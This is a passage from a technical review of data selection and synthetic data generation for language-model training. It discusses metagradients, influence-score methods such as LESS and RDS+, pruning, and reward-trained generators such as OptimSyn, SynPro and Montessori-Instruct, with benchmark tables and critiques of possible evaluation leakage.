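Metagradients have produced some of the strongest results. Engstrom and colleagues train a model, compute how the final loss would change with the weight of each training example (the metagradient), adjust the weights to lower the loss, and train again. Their improvement was twice the previous leader's in DataComp-small, a competition to select training data for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For the language model Gemma-2B, their selection beat existing selection methods as well as training on all the data.

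Recomputing the metagradient helps with the duplicates described earlier. In that example, the loss was (x − 1)² + (y − 1)², A and its copy A′ each raised x by 0.6, and C raised y by 0.5. At the start, increasing the weight of A or A′ reduces the loss at a rate of 1.2, compared with 1.0 for C. Once the training data include A, the rate for A′ drops to 0.48 while the rate for C stays at 1.0. A developer who recomputes the metagradient would therefore increase the weight of C, whereas one who keeps the first set of scores would add the copy.

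Selecting data with metagradients requires a training run that responds smoothly to changes in the data. Metagradients here are the derivatives of the final loss with respect to the weights on training examples. Engstrom and colleagues found that metagradients from standard training routines are often unhelpful because the final loss can change erratically as those weights change, so they had to modify the training routine as well as compute the derivatives.

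Repeatedly training a large model to choose its data would take too much computation, so other methods learn a reusable rule. In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used metagradients to train a model that estimates the value of any single piece of data. Filtering with these estimates substantially reduced the compute needed for training across a range of model sizes and datasets. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proposes learning such a rule once and applying it to data collected later. A rule that rates each example on its own loses part of the advantage of repeated metagradients, because it assigns two copies of an example the same value.

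### Larger pools and stronger baselines

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most demanding comparison for targeted fine-tuning in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and trained Llama-2-7B on them. They used two random baselines, one drawn from the whole pool and a balanced one drawn equally from each source dataset. They also tested RDS+, which compares the model's internal activations on a training example with those on a reference example.

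| Task | Random | Balanced random | LESS | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 17.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.5 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0 | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 83.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
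| AlpacaEval (general chat) | 18.4 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 40.9 | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

LESS beat ordinary random selection by 3.3 points and balanced random selection, which draws equally from each source, by 2.0. Most of the 3.3-point gain comes from AlpacaEval, where balanced random selection gave most of the same improvement without any scoring. On the other six tasks, LESS was only 0.7 points ahead of ordinary random selection on average, and on programming it was 7.4 points behind. Each random result is an average of three runs, while LESS and RDS+ had one run per task.

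RDS+ had the best average, although Xia and colleagues had found a similar method worse than random selection. Their version used only the last token's activations, whereas RDS+ takes a weighted average over all the tokens. LESS's large lead over activation similarity in their study was therefore partly due to their using a weak version of that method.

Ivison and colleagues then enlarged the pool to 5.8 million examples and again selected 10,000 for each task. The average for RDS+ rose to 50.5, while balanced random selection fell to 41.1. Four of the seven methods they tested did worse with the larger pool. They did not test LESS, because computing its gradients for the whole pool would have exceeded their computing budget. Their finding that many selection methods do worse than random selection therefore concerns other methods, mainly ones based on the model's loss. It remains open whether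 influence scores would benefit from a larger pool, which offers more good examples but also more chances for large errors.

### Selecting for many tasks at once

In broad instruction tuning, the result depends heavily on how the developer combines scores across tasks. When Dai and colleagues selected data for seven benchmarks at once, LESS scored slightly below random selection. The corrected methods BIDS and DRIFT, tested in separate experiments, each beat random selection by just over a point.

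In *ICONS*, Wu, Xia and colleagues (2025) found larger gains in models that process both images and text. They computed LESS-style scores for each task separately. Each example received a vote for every task on which its score was in the top fifth, and they kept the 20% of examples with the most votes. The table compares the resulting models with a model trained on the whole pool.

| Pool | Size of pool | Random 20% | ICONS 20% |
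|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-FLAN | 186,000 | 91.6% | 99.8% |
| LLaVA | 665,000 | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Cambrian | 7 million | 95.4% | 98.8% |

Voting uses only each example's rank within a task, so a task with unusually high scores cannot dominate the selection. On LLaVA, training on 60% of the pool gave more than 102% of the performance from training on the whole pool. The 20% selection also carried over fairly well to tasks not used in the scoring, reaching 95.5% to 113.9% of whole-pool performance.

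The results on Cambrian show that influence scores can work on a pool of several million examples if a developer has enough compute to calculate them. For text models, Ivison and colleagues tested a similar setting, selecting 326,000 examples for seven tasks from the pool of 5.8 million. RDS+ averaged 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection and 49.5 for a human-curated mixture. They did not run LESS in this setting either.

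### Whether scoring repays its cost

Most comparisons give each method the same number of training examples and ignore the computation spent on scoring. Computing an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on that example once. If training the target model once on the whole pool costs 1, the total cost of selection is roughly

share of the pool kept + checkpoints × (size of scoring model / size of target model)

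Suppose a developer keeps 5% of the pool and computes gradients at one checkpoint. If the scoring model is as large as the target model, selection and training together take 1.05 times the computation of training on the whole pool. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size, the total falls to 0.15 times. With the same computation, the developer could train on a random 15% of the pool, which is three times as much data. With four checkpoints, as in LESS, the total rises to 0.45 times, not counting the warm-up run.

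Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, compared selection methods by training more than 600 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They kept between 2.5% and 100% of a mixed instruction pool and tested the models on MMLU, BBH and IFEval. With equal amounts of training data, the influence-based method LESS was consistently the best. Once they counted the computation used for scoring, simple word matching and small embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for comparison, gave better results for the same total computation on 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models.

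LESS overtook these low-compute methods only when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for one with 70 billion. Yin and Rush estimate from curves fitted to smaller models that the target model has to be about ten times as large as the scoring model for this to happen. A developer can also spread the computation over several tasks, because the pool's gradients need computing only once. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the most efficient alternatives after 10 tasks and surpassed them after 20.

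The estimate favours methods that need little compute, because Yin and Rush assume in their curves that every method reaches the same performance once the model has trained on the whole pool. But with Mistral-7B, training on Xia and colleagues' 5% selections beat training on the whole pool on all three benchmarks. When that happens, more training on unselected data would not make up the difference, and a developer who wants the best possible model may accept the extra compute. RDS+ weakens this argument for LESS, because it needs no gradients and also beat training on the whole pool when Ivison and colleagues used it to select more than a million examples.

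### Removing harmful examples

Instead of keeping the best examples, a developer can remove the worst. The expected gain is smaller. In the earlier model, where a score is usefulness plus independent error and both follow a bell curve, the average usefulness of the examples kept exceeds the pool's average by

ρ × σ × i

Here ρ is the correlation between score and usefulness, σ is the standard deviation of usefulness in the pool, and i depends only on the share kept. It is 2.06 for the top 5%, 1.40 for the top 20%, 0.80 for the top half and 0.20 for the top 90%. Removing the lowest-scoring tenth therefore raises average usefulness about a tenth as much as keeping only the top 5%.

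Removing low-scoring examples is also less risky than selecting high-scoring ones. In the invented pool described earlier, 1% of examples were artefacts with inflated scores, and they made up 66% of the top-scoring 1%. If the developer removed the lowest-scoring 10% instead, nearly all the artefacts would remain, but they would make up only 1.1% of the training data.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested removal on data for a reward model, which predicts which of two texts people prefer. Their training set had about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, and they estimated each example's influence on 100 reference pairs. They then removed the examples estimated to be most harmful and retrained Llama-3.2-1B. Removing 10% raised accuracy by 1.5% compared with training on the full dataset. Removing the same share at random or by gradient similarity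 worked less well. However, the test set had only 1,000 pairs, and the gain over the full dataset was not statistically significant.

Gradient similarity was no better than random selection at finding harmful examples, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of examples that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, accuracy fell to chance. Removing the top 30% according to influence functions only reduced it to about 56%. The two methods largely agreed on which examples were most harmful, but hardly at all on which were most helpful. The researchers suggest that harmful examples lie where the loss curves sharply, so the Hessian matters more for finding them, but this is speculation based on one small dataset and one small model.

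Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, applied removal to LIMO, a curated set of mathematics problems with long worked solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the whole set and compared its answers on a mathematics benchmark before and after. This gave one group of questions that fine-tuning had fixed and another that it had broken. They then tried three rules:

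- remove the 20% of examples that contributed least to the newly correct answers;
- remove the 10% that contributed most to the newly incorrect answers;
- remove 10% that met both conditions.

The combined rule scored highest, averaging 25.4% over four other mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for removing a random 10% of the data. The other two rules scored 23.5% and 24.5%, both below random removal. Training on the full dataset scored only about 23%, so random removal achieved two-thirds of the combined rule's gain. Each result comes from a single training run, so the combined rule's 0.8-point lead over random removal is weak evidence that it selects better data.

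The same selections did not help a model from another family. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the combined rule averaged 54.8% and random removal averaged 55.0%. When Humane and colleagues removed half the data for Llama, influence-based selection was best on three benchmarks and random selection was slightly ahead on one.

### Rewriting influential examples

An example can matter to a behaviour even if adding or removing it has little effect. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* by changing the answers in influential training examples. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

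Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples. They used influence functions and 300 reference questions to pick the 1,600 examples estimated to help abstention most and the 1,600 estimated to harm it most. In separate experiments, they deleted each group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced the answers with short refusals. They then retrained each model with the examples in the same order and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

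Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Neither change reliably beat the same change to random examples, and using 3,200 examples did not help. Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
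|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The likely explanation is that influence functions found relevant questions. Many of the selected examples, at both ends of the ranking, involved questions that a model should decline, and some of the original answers attempted them anyway. Rewriting turned these examples into direct training for abstention. The experiment therefore supports using influence scores to find relevant examples, but not to predict what those examples do without rewriting. Ranking by the absolute value of the score also worked well on OLMo2-1B.

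On all four models, rewriting increased the share of abstentions that were on answerable questions. When Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B, rewriting the "helpful" examples raised the score on one set of harmful prompts from 79% to 88%. But the score on XSTest, which checks that a model does not refuse harmless requests, fell from 52% to 25%. Rewriting random examples barely changed either score.

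These results do not directly contradict the gains from LESS, because LESS trains only on the selected examples, whereas deleting or doubling 2.5% of a dataset leaves the rest in place. The choice of method may also matter. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found gradient similarity better than influence functions at identifying helpful examples, but it did about as well as random selection in Luo and colleagues' comparison of ways to choose examples for rewriting.

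### Conditions that favour a gain

Selection can help more when the budget is small, as the values of i above suggest. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, BIDS's lead over random selection shrank from 1.1 points to 0.4 when the budget rose from 10% to 15% of the pool. But with a very small budget, the selected examples come only from the extreme top of the ranking, where artefacts and near-duplicates do the most damage.

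The pool must also contain examples that vary widely in usefulness, which means a large σ in the formula. LIMO offered little room for improvement because its creators had already filtered it. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the gain was largest on Vision-FLAN, where training on a random fifth of the data lost the most performance. Pool size matters less than this spread, since Vision-FLAN was also the smallest of their three pools.

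The reference set has to resemble the eventual test. Ivison and colleagues tested this for RDS+ by replacing reference examples from the seven benchmarks with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat questions. With Llama-2-7B, the average barely changed, from 50.9 to 50.4. With Llama-3.1-8B and a newer pool, it fell from 76.1 to 67.3, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. The chat score improved, but TyDiQA fell from 72.1 to 49.4 and SQuAD from 90.2 to 66.3. An accurate influence score could have the same problem, because it too would favour data for the wrong target.

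Gains are more common when the selection rule enforces variety. In pilot experiments, Ivison and colleagues got the best results by going through the reference examples in turn and taking the best remaining match for each, which stops a few reference examples from determining the whole selection. Zhao and colleagues' similarity penalty and Su and colleagues' quotas, described earlier, also outperformed plain top-k selection.

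## Training a generator with estimated influence as its reward

Fan and colleagues' method, OptimSyn, uses influence scores to train a generator that writes fine-tuning data for medicine and the humanities. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents SynPro, which uses influence scores to train generators that rewrite web text for pretraining. Both methods improved the target model, but neither relied on the influence score alone. When Yu and Xiong dropped either the reward for text quality or the reward for faithfulness to the source, the trained generator was no more useful than an untrained one.

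### The training loop

Training repeats four steps:

1. The generator writes several candidate examples for the same prompt, which usually contains a source document.
2. A scoring program estimates each candidate's influence on the reference set, using the target model's gradients or losses.
3. The program turns each score into a reward, often after checking the candidate for faults such as broken formatting.
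4. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write the candidates with above-average rewards and less likely to write the others.

Raising the probability of one text also raises the probability of similar texts, so that kind of example becomes more common. After training the generator, the developer uses it to write a full dataset and trains the target model on that dataset. Some researchers compute the reward by training on the candidates, or with a metagradient, as in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026). OptimSyn and SynPro use estimates that need less compute.

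Text generators need reinforcement learning because words, unlike numbers, can't be changed by a tiny amount to see whether the score rises. *TarDiff* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates medical measurements, such as heart rates, with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, *TarDiff* also shifts the numbers in the direction that should most increase estimated influence. When the task was to predict deaths in intensive care, the estimated influence of the generated data fell as these shifts got stronger, yet the classifier trained on the data did best near the strongest setting. When the task was to predict the length of a patient's stay, influence and accuracy rose together.

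OptimSyn and SynPro both use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward only with the others for the same prompt. The result is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table gives two invented groups of four candidates. Their scores are the same except for candidate A's, which an artefact makes ten times as high in the second group.

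| Candidate | Reward | Advantage | Reward with artefact | Advantage with artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.23 | 8.0 | 1.73 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.54 |
| D (invalid) | −0.1 | −1.54 | −0.1 | −0.69 |

In the first group, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.32. The artefact in the second group raises A's advantage only moderately, because no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73. It affects the other candidates more. Training encourages B in the first group but discourages it in the second, almost as strongly as it discourages the invalid D.

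Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Rewards of 0.404, 0.401, 0.400 and 0.395 produce the same advantages as the first group. If the candidates for a prompt are about equally useful, errors in the scores determine which of them training reinforces. These errors partly cancel over many prompts, but the effect of an artefact that raises scores on every prompt does not.

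Larger groups make the comparison more reliable. When Fan and colleagues increased the group from 5 to 10 and 15 candidates, the rewards rose higher and varied less, and the resulting data gave better benchmark scores. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the generator and penalises it for moving away from the original model. Both measures slow the search for high rewards, whether those rewards come from useful text or from artefacts.

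### OptimSyn

Reinforcement learning in OptimSyn changes only the model that writes rubrics, which starts as Qwen3-8B-Instruct and writes five rubrics for each document. A separate teacher model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, follows the rubrics to write questions and answers. The documents are 18,665 passages from humanities and social science books and 26,435 medical texts. The target model is Qwen3-8B-Base, which Fan and colleagues first train briefly on a tenth of the initial synthetic data so that they can compute LESS-style scores.

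A pair that passes the checks on format, triviality and safety receives its influence score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a pair that fails receives −0.1. Raw influence scores can be negative, so without rescaling, a valid pair with a score of −0.3 would receive less than an invalid one. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to write software repair tasks and to solve them. A task that passes four checks receives the cosine between its gradient and the reference gradient, and a task that fails any of them receives zero. With this reward, a broken task does receive more than a working task with a negative cosine.

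None of OptimSyn's checks tests whether an answer is true. The main protection is the teacher, a strong model that reads the source document and is not updated during training. The rubric writer can raise the score only through its instructions to the teacher, which probably makes malformed text hard to produce. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward partly reflects random variation in what the teacher writes, which can make training unstable.

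Rewarding the final pair leaves the rubric unchecked. Fan and colleagues print one rubric for a text on medieval hospitals that also asks for answers about how "a type of game uses power", a subject the text never mentions. If the teacher ignores such an instruction, the rubric writer loses no reward. Fan and colleagues do not say whether this rubric comes from before or after training. They found that training generally made the rubrics more varied and tied them more closely to their source documents.

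They then trained the target model on the resulting data, about 26,000 pairs in medicine, and compared it with models trained on eight or nine public datasets in the humanities and five in medicine. The column for other datasets below gives the best result from any of them on each benchmark. The last column is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the target model.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Best other dataset | OptimSyn | Qwen3-8B-Instruct |
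|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanities** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (history) | 22.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 49.9 |
| SuperGPQA (history) | 20.8 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 23.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| BBH | 35.6 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 85.2 |
| HellaSwag | 35.7 | 83.0 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| DROP | 45.7 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 80.7 |
| **Medicine** | | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 46.0 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 60.4 |
| SuperGPQA (health) | 28.1 | 35.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
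| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.4 | 14.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| HealthBench | 70.1 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 87.7 |
| PubMedQA | 65.9 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 65.7 |
| MedQA | 51.5 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |

OptimSyn beat the starting model on every benchmark. Compared with the best other dataset for each benchmark, it won on four, tied on MedQA and lost on seven. The paper claims decisive wins on the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam and on HealthBench, but its own results show losses on both. No dataset did well on every benchmark, though, and OptimSyn had the highest average in both fields. In medicine it averaged 53.4, compared with 51.5 for the runner-up.

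These datasets also differ in size, style and the models that wrote them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the influence reward itself. Fan and colleagues isolated the reward's effect better by keeping the medical pipeline and replacing influence with other scores. The average was 53.4 with influence, 50.1 with a combined rating of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, 48.5 with the quality ratings of QuRating, and 47.8 with a measure of similarity to educational web text. Influence was best on four of the six benchmarks, but not on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench.

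This is good evidence that influence was a better reward than the alternatives. It does not show how much reinforcement learning added, because the paper's tables include no result for the same teacher with the untrained rubric writer. Some of the improvement over the starting model must come from training on answers by a 235-billion-parameter model.

Fan and colleagues also tested the link between influence and accuracy on random subsets of their synthetic data. A fitted curve explained 57% of the variation in accuracy for subsets of 2,000 examples and 54% for subsets of 4,000. At high influence scores, further increases brought smaller gains in accuracy.

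### MedQA as both reference set and benchmark

For medicine, Fan and colleagues used the 1,273 questions in the MedQA test split as the reference set and also report MedQA accuracy. They argue that this is fair because no reference question enters the training data, but information about the questions can still reach the target model through the reward. The reward is higher for data that lower the loss on those questions, so it can steer the rubric writer towards their topics and answer format. If the reported accuracy comes from the same questions, it does not measure performance on new ones.

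The paper does not state which MedQA questions it used for evaluation. The test split is the usual choice, but a check for overlap between the reference set and the benchmarks lists no exact matches for MedQA. If the reference set and the evaluation had both used the test split, every question would have matched. Either the evaluation used other questions or the check did not work as described. Until that is clear, the MedQA result should not count as evidence of generalisation.

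Other results in the paper suggest that any leak had a limited effect. With a random 100 of the MedQA questions as the reference set, MedQA accuracy was 51.4%, no better than the starting model's. It rose to 57.4% with 500 questions and 60.6% with 1,000. A leak could explain this rise, but PubMedQA accuracy also rose, from 69.5% to 76.8% and then 79.6%, although the reference set contained no PubMedQA questions. A larger reference set probably gave a better estimate of what helps in medicine generally. In a separate comparison, apparently with a smaller teacher, OptimSyn used the MedQA test split as its reference set but scored only 52.1% on MedQA, compared with 78.6% on PubMedQA.

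The other five medical benchmarks are a fairer test, since the overlap check found almost no shared material. OptimSyn raised scores by 14.8 points on PubMedQA, 11.0 on MMLU-Pro, 10.2 on SuperGPQA and 4.8 on HealthBench. The gain of 0.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam is too small to mean much. The influence reward's advantage does not depend on MedQA, the questionable benchmark, since excluding it reduces the lead over the next-best reward only from 3.3 points to 2.7.

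In the humanities, Fan and colleagues used the development split of MMLU-Pro's history questions as the reference set and tested on the test split. Xiao and colleagues separated reference and test data more fully by taking their reference tasks from BeyondSWE, which is not among the four benchmarks they report. After three rounds, their model solved 50.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. This was 7.8 percentage points more than the starting model and 3.4 more than an earlier self-play method.

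Even a properly separated reference set strongly affects what the generator produces. TarDiff shows this for deaths in intensive care, which are rare in the data. The researchers measured how well a classifier identified the patients who died, using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, F1 was 0.056 with real data alone. Adding generated data raised it to 0.066 when the reference set contained only survivors, 0.108 when it contained all patients, and 0.163 when it contained only patients who died.

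### SynPro

SynPro addresses a shortage of text for pretraining. Developers who have less human-written text than a model needs usually train on the same text repeatedly, but this soon stops helping. Yu and Xiong train two small generators to present the same documents in new forms. One rephrases a document, and the other turns it into questions and answers.

The target model trains on the original and rewritten text until its loss on the reference set stops improving. Yu and Xiong then train the generators against this version of the target model, have them rewrite all the documents again, and add the new text to the training data. Each round therefore uses new influence scores, which matters because scores from early in training correlated only weakly with later ones. OptimSyn, by contrast, warms up its target model once and computes its scores on that model.

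SynPro estimates influence by reversing the usual question. As in TracIn, a small training step on a candidate text lowers the reference-set loss by about η(r · g), where η is the learning rate and r and g are the gradients of the reference set and the text. A small step on the reference set moves the parameters by −ηr, so the loss on the text falls by about η(g · r), which is the same number. Yu and Xiong can therefore measure

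influence score = loss on the text − loss on the text after training on the reference set

They train a copy of the target model once on the reference set. Scoring a candidate then takes two forward passes, one through the original model and one through the trained copy, and doesn't require the candidate's gradient.

The symmetry holds only for small, plain gradient steps. The effect of a larger step also depends on the curvature of the two losses, which can differ, and optimisers such as AdamW rescale each parameter's step. The estimate also corresponds to a dot product rather than a cosine, so the length of a text's gradient can still affect it.

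The influence score is one of three rewards:

reward = quality + faithfulness + 3 × influence

DataMan, a small language model trained to rate text, provides the quality score. Faithfulness is either 1 or 0. A rephrased document gets 1 only if it is close enough in meaning to the source, keeps the source's layout, and is at most 25% longer. For questions and answers, a separate model judges whether the source supports them. Yu and Xiong chose the factor of 3 to put the rewards on similar scales, so it does not mean influence counts three times as much.

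They compared SynPro with four ways of using the same limited text: repeating all of it, repeating only the parts with the highest quality ratings, repeating parts chosen by MATES, and rephrasing it with RePro, an earlier method that uses only the quality and faithfulness rewards. They also trained models on unique text, as if there were no shortage. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks, and its last column shows how much of the gap between full repetition and unique text SynPro closed. It leaves out the two selective forms of repetition, which closed at most 12% of that gap.

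| Parameters | Text available (tokens) | Repetition | RePro | SynPro | Unique text | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 43.6 | 45.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 88% |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 47.9 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 79% |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 47.3 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 111% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 106% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | not tested | 58.6 | 57.8 | 124% |

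SynPro beat repetition by 3.5 to 4.4 points and sometimes did better than unique text. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it beat unique text on four benchmarks and lost on five. Its biggest win was 5.2 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and its biggest loss was 3.4 points on HellaSwag. For each pass over the available text, SynPro used about five times as much computation as repetition with the 400-million-parameter model and 2.6 times as much with the 1.1-billion-parameter one.

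The reference set is FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions. Yu and Xiong state that it does not overlap with their evaluation benchmarks, but the original FLAN collection includes training questions from several of those benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA. Even if the reference set contains no test questions, the influence reward may favour text in the format of these benchmarks.

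Two further results suggest that format was not the main source of the gain. SynPro reached a lower loss than repetition on ordinary web text, for example 3.242 against 3.359 on the C4 dataset. And when Yu and Xiong fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter models on FLAN, which gave all of them practice with the format, SynPro's lead over repetition shrank only from 4.1 points to 3.7.

### Removing one reward at a time

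Yu and Xiong tested the rewards separately on the 400-million-parameter model with 0.8 billion tokens of text. Each row below is a complete run of the method with different rewards. In the row without reinforcement learning, the original generator received the same two instructions but no training.

| Rewards for the generator | Average accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, faithfulness and influence | 50.3 | 79% |
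| Quality and faithfulness | 49.1 | 52% |
| Quality and influence | 48.5 | 39% |
| Faithfulness and influence | 47.9 | 26% |
| No reinforcement learning | 48.5 | 39% |

The influence reward helped when the faithfulness and quality rewards were also in place. Adding it raised accuracy by 1.2 points, increasing the share of the gap recovered from 52% to 79%, and Yu and Xiong found that removing it hurt every category of benchmark. But removing either of the other rewards did more damage. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points without the faithfulness reward, to the generator's level before reinforcement learning, and by 2.4 points without the quality reward, to below that level.

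Yu and Xiong do not report how much these results vary between runs, so the difference of 0.6 points between the worst row and the untrained generator could be chance. The larger drops from the full method are less likely to be chance, and they indicate that the influence score does not reliably penalise the faults that the quality and faithfulness rewards detect.

A direct measurement supports this for faithfulness. In a sample of rewritten documents, influence and faithfulness scores had a correlation of −0.09, so texts that departed from their sources scored about as well on influence as texts that followed them. If the sample came from SynPro's trained generator, most of the texts were already faithful, which would make any relationship harder to detect.

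### Faithfulness and the shift towards factual questions

Yu and Xiong had three versions of each generator rewrite 1,000 documents not used in training: the untrained model, a model trained without the faithfulness reward, and the full SynPro version. For rephrasing, the table gives the average BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. For questions and answers, it gives the share that a judge model found faithful to the source.

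| Generator | Similarity of rephrased text | Faithful questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.68 | 34.8% |
| Trained without the faithfulness reward | 0.52 | 55.0% |
| SynPro | 0.75 | 96.1% |

Without the faithfulness reward, training made rephrased documents less similar to their sources but made questions and answers more faithful. Yu and Xiong attribute the drop in similarity to optimising quality alone, but they do not make clear whether that generator also received the influence reward. The result therefore shows why the faithfulness reward was needed, but not that the influence reward caused the drop.

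SynPro's own figures are partly circular because they come from the same similarity measure and judge that supplied its rewards. Independent checks gave smaller differences in the same direction. In 76% of SynPro's question sets, at least four-fifths of the names of people, places and organisations also appeared in the source, compared with 62% for the untrained generator.

SynPro's rephrased text also did not collapse onto a few topics. When Yu and Xiong grouped documents by meaning, 99.2% of SynPro's versions stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. However, a separate model trained only on unique human-written text could predict SynPro's text somewhat more easily than the original documents, which suggests a small loss of variety.

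The generator's questions did change. After two updates, the share of factual questions, which ask for a specific name, date or place, had risen from 45.3% to 54.1%, while analytical and comparative questions had become less common. For a text about the Delphi method, a way of collecting expert opinions, the initial generator produced a question about the field in which the method emerged, with the answer "Military". The later generator produced a question about the method's origin, with an answer that included the country and the decades.

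Yu and Xiong interpret this as the influence reward steering the generator towards facts that the target model had not yet learned. That is plausible, but many of FLAN's tasks have short factual answers, so the reward may also favour text in that form. Separating the two explanations would require comparison with a generator updated over the same rounds without the influence reward, and Yu and Xiong do not report question types for such a generator. The shift is not necessarily harmful, since SynPro's largest advantages over RePro were on knowledge benchmarks. It could become a problem over many more rounds, but SynPro stopped improving after three rounds.

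### Influence as the only reward

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Yu and Xiong trained a generator with influence as its only reward. OptimSyn always used validity checks and a fixed teacher, and SynPro's ablations always combined influence with a quality or faithfulness reward. Dropping either reward gave poor results, so influence alone probably would not have worked well in SynPro, but these results do not show what kind of text such a generator would write. The generator without the quality reward did worst, and Yu and Xiong publish no measurements of its text. Its output may have been malformed, repetitive or less informative, and benchmark accuracy cannot distinguish between these.

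## Training the model to check or replace the estimate

A developer who does not trust an influence estimate can train the target model on the data and measure what changes. The developer can use this measurement in place of the estimate as a generator's reward, or as an occasional check that high scores still lead to better models. Training takes much more computation than scoring, so researchers base these rewards on training runs far shorter than the one they care about.

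### Montessori-Instruct

Li, Yu and Xiong (2024), in *Montessori-Instruct*, measure the effect of one example over one training step. Their generator, Llama3-8B-Instruct, writes instructions and answers for a target model, either Llama3-8B or the smaller TinyLlama-1.1B. They first train the target model briefly on 1,000 of these examples. For each of about 10,000 further examples, they load this checkpoint, train it on that example for one step and compute

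measured effect = reference-set loss before the step − reference-set loss after it

Unlike a dot product, this measurement accounts for the optimiser's actual update and the curvature of the reference-set loss. It would correctly give zero for candidate C in the first section, where curvature cancelled the predicted benefit. But it only estimates the effect of retraining, because it leaves out the rest of the training run and the other examples in it.

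Li, Yu and Xiong pair instructions that the generator wrote for the same prompt, one that lowered the reference-set loss and one that raised it. They then train the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better instruction in each pair more likely relative to the worse one and limits how far the generator moves from its original version. Only the sign of the effect matters, so an example with an abnormally large effect counts no more than any other. But a pair with effects just above and just below zero, a difference that may be noise, counts as much as a clear one.

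The trained generator writes 10,000 new examples for the target model. The table compares this method with other ways of using the same generator for Llama3-8B. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model trained on the untrained generator's data. The first row is that baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The last column averages five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

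| Signal for the generator | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 50.0% | 6.49 | 58.8 |
| Ratings by GPT-4o | 53.4% | 6.73 | 58.9 |
| Target model's loss on the example | 52.3% | 6.66 | 58.7 |
| Measured effect | 54.9% | 6.90 | 59.2 |
| Best half by measured effect reused as prompts, no training | 50.6% | 6.62 | 56.5 |

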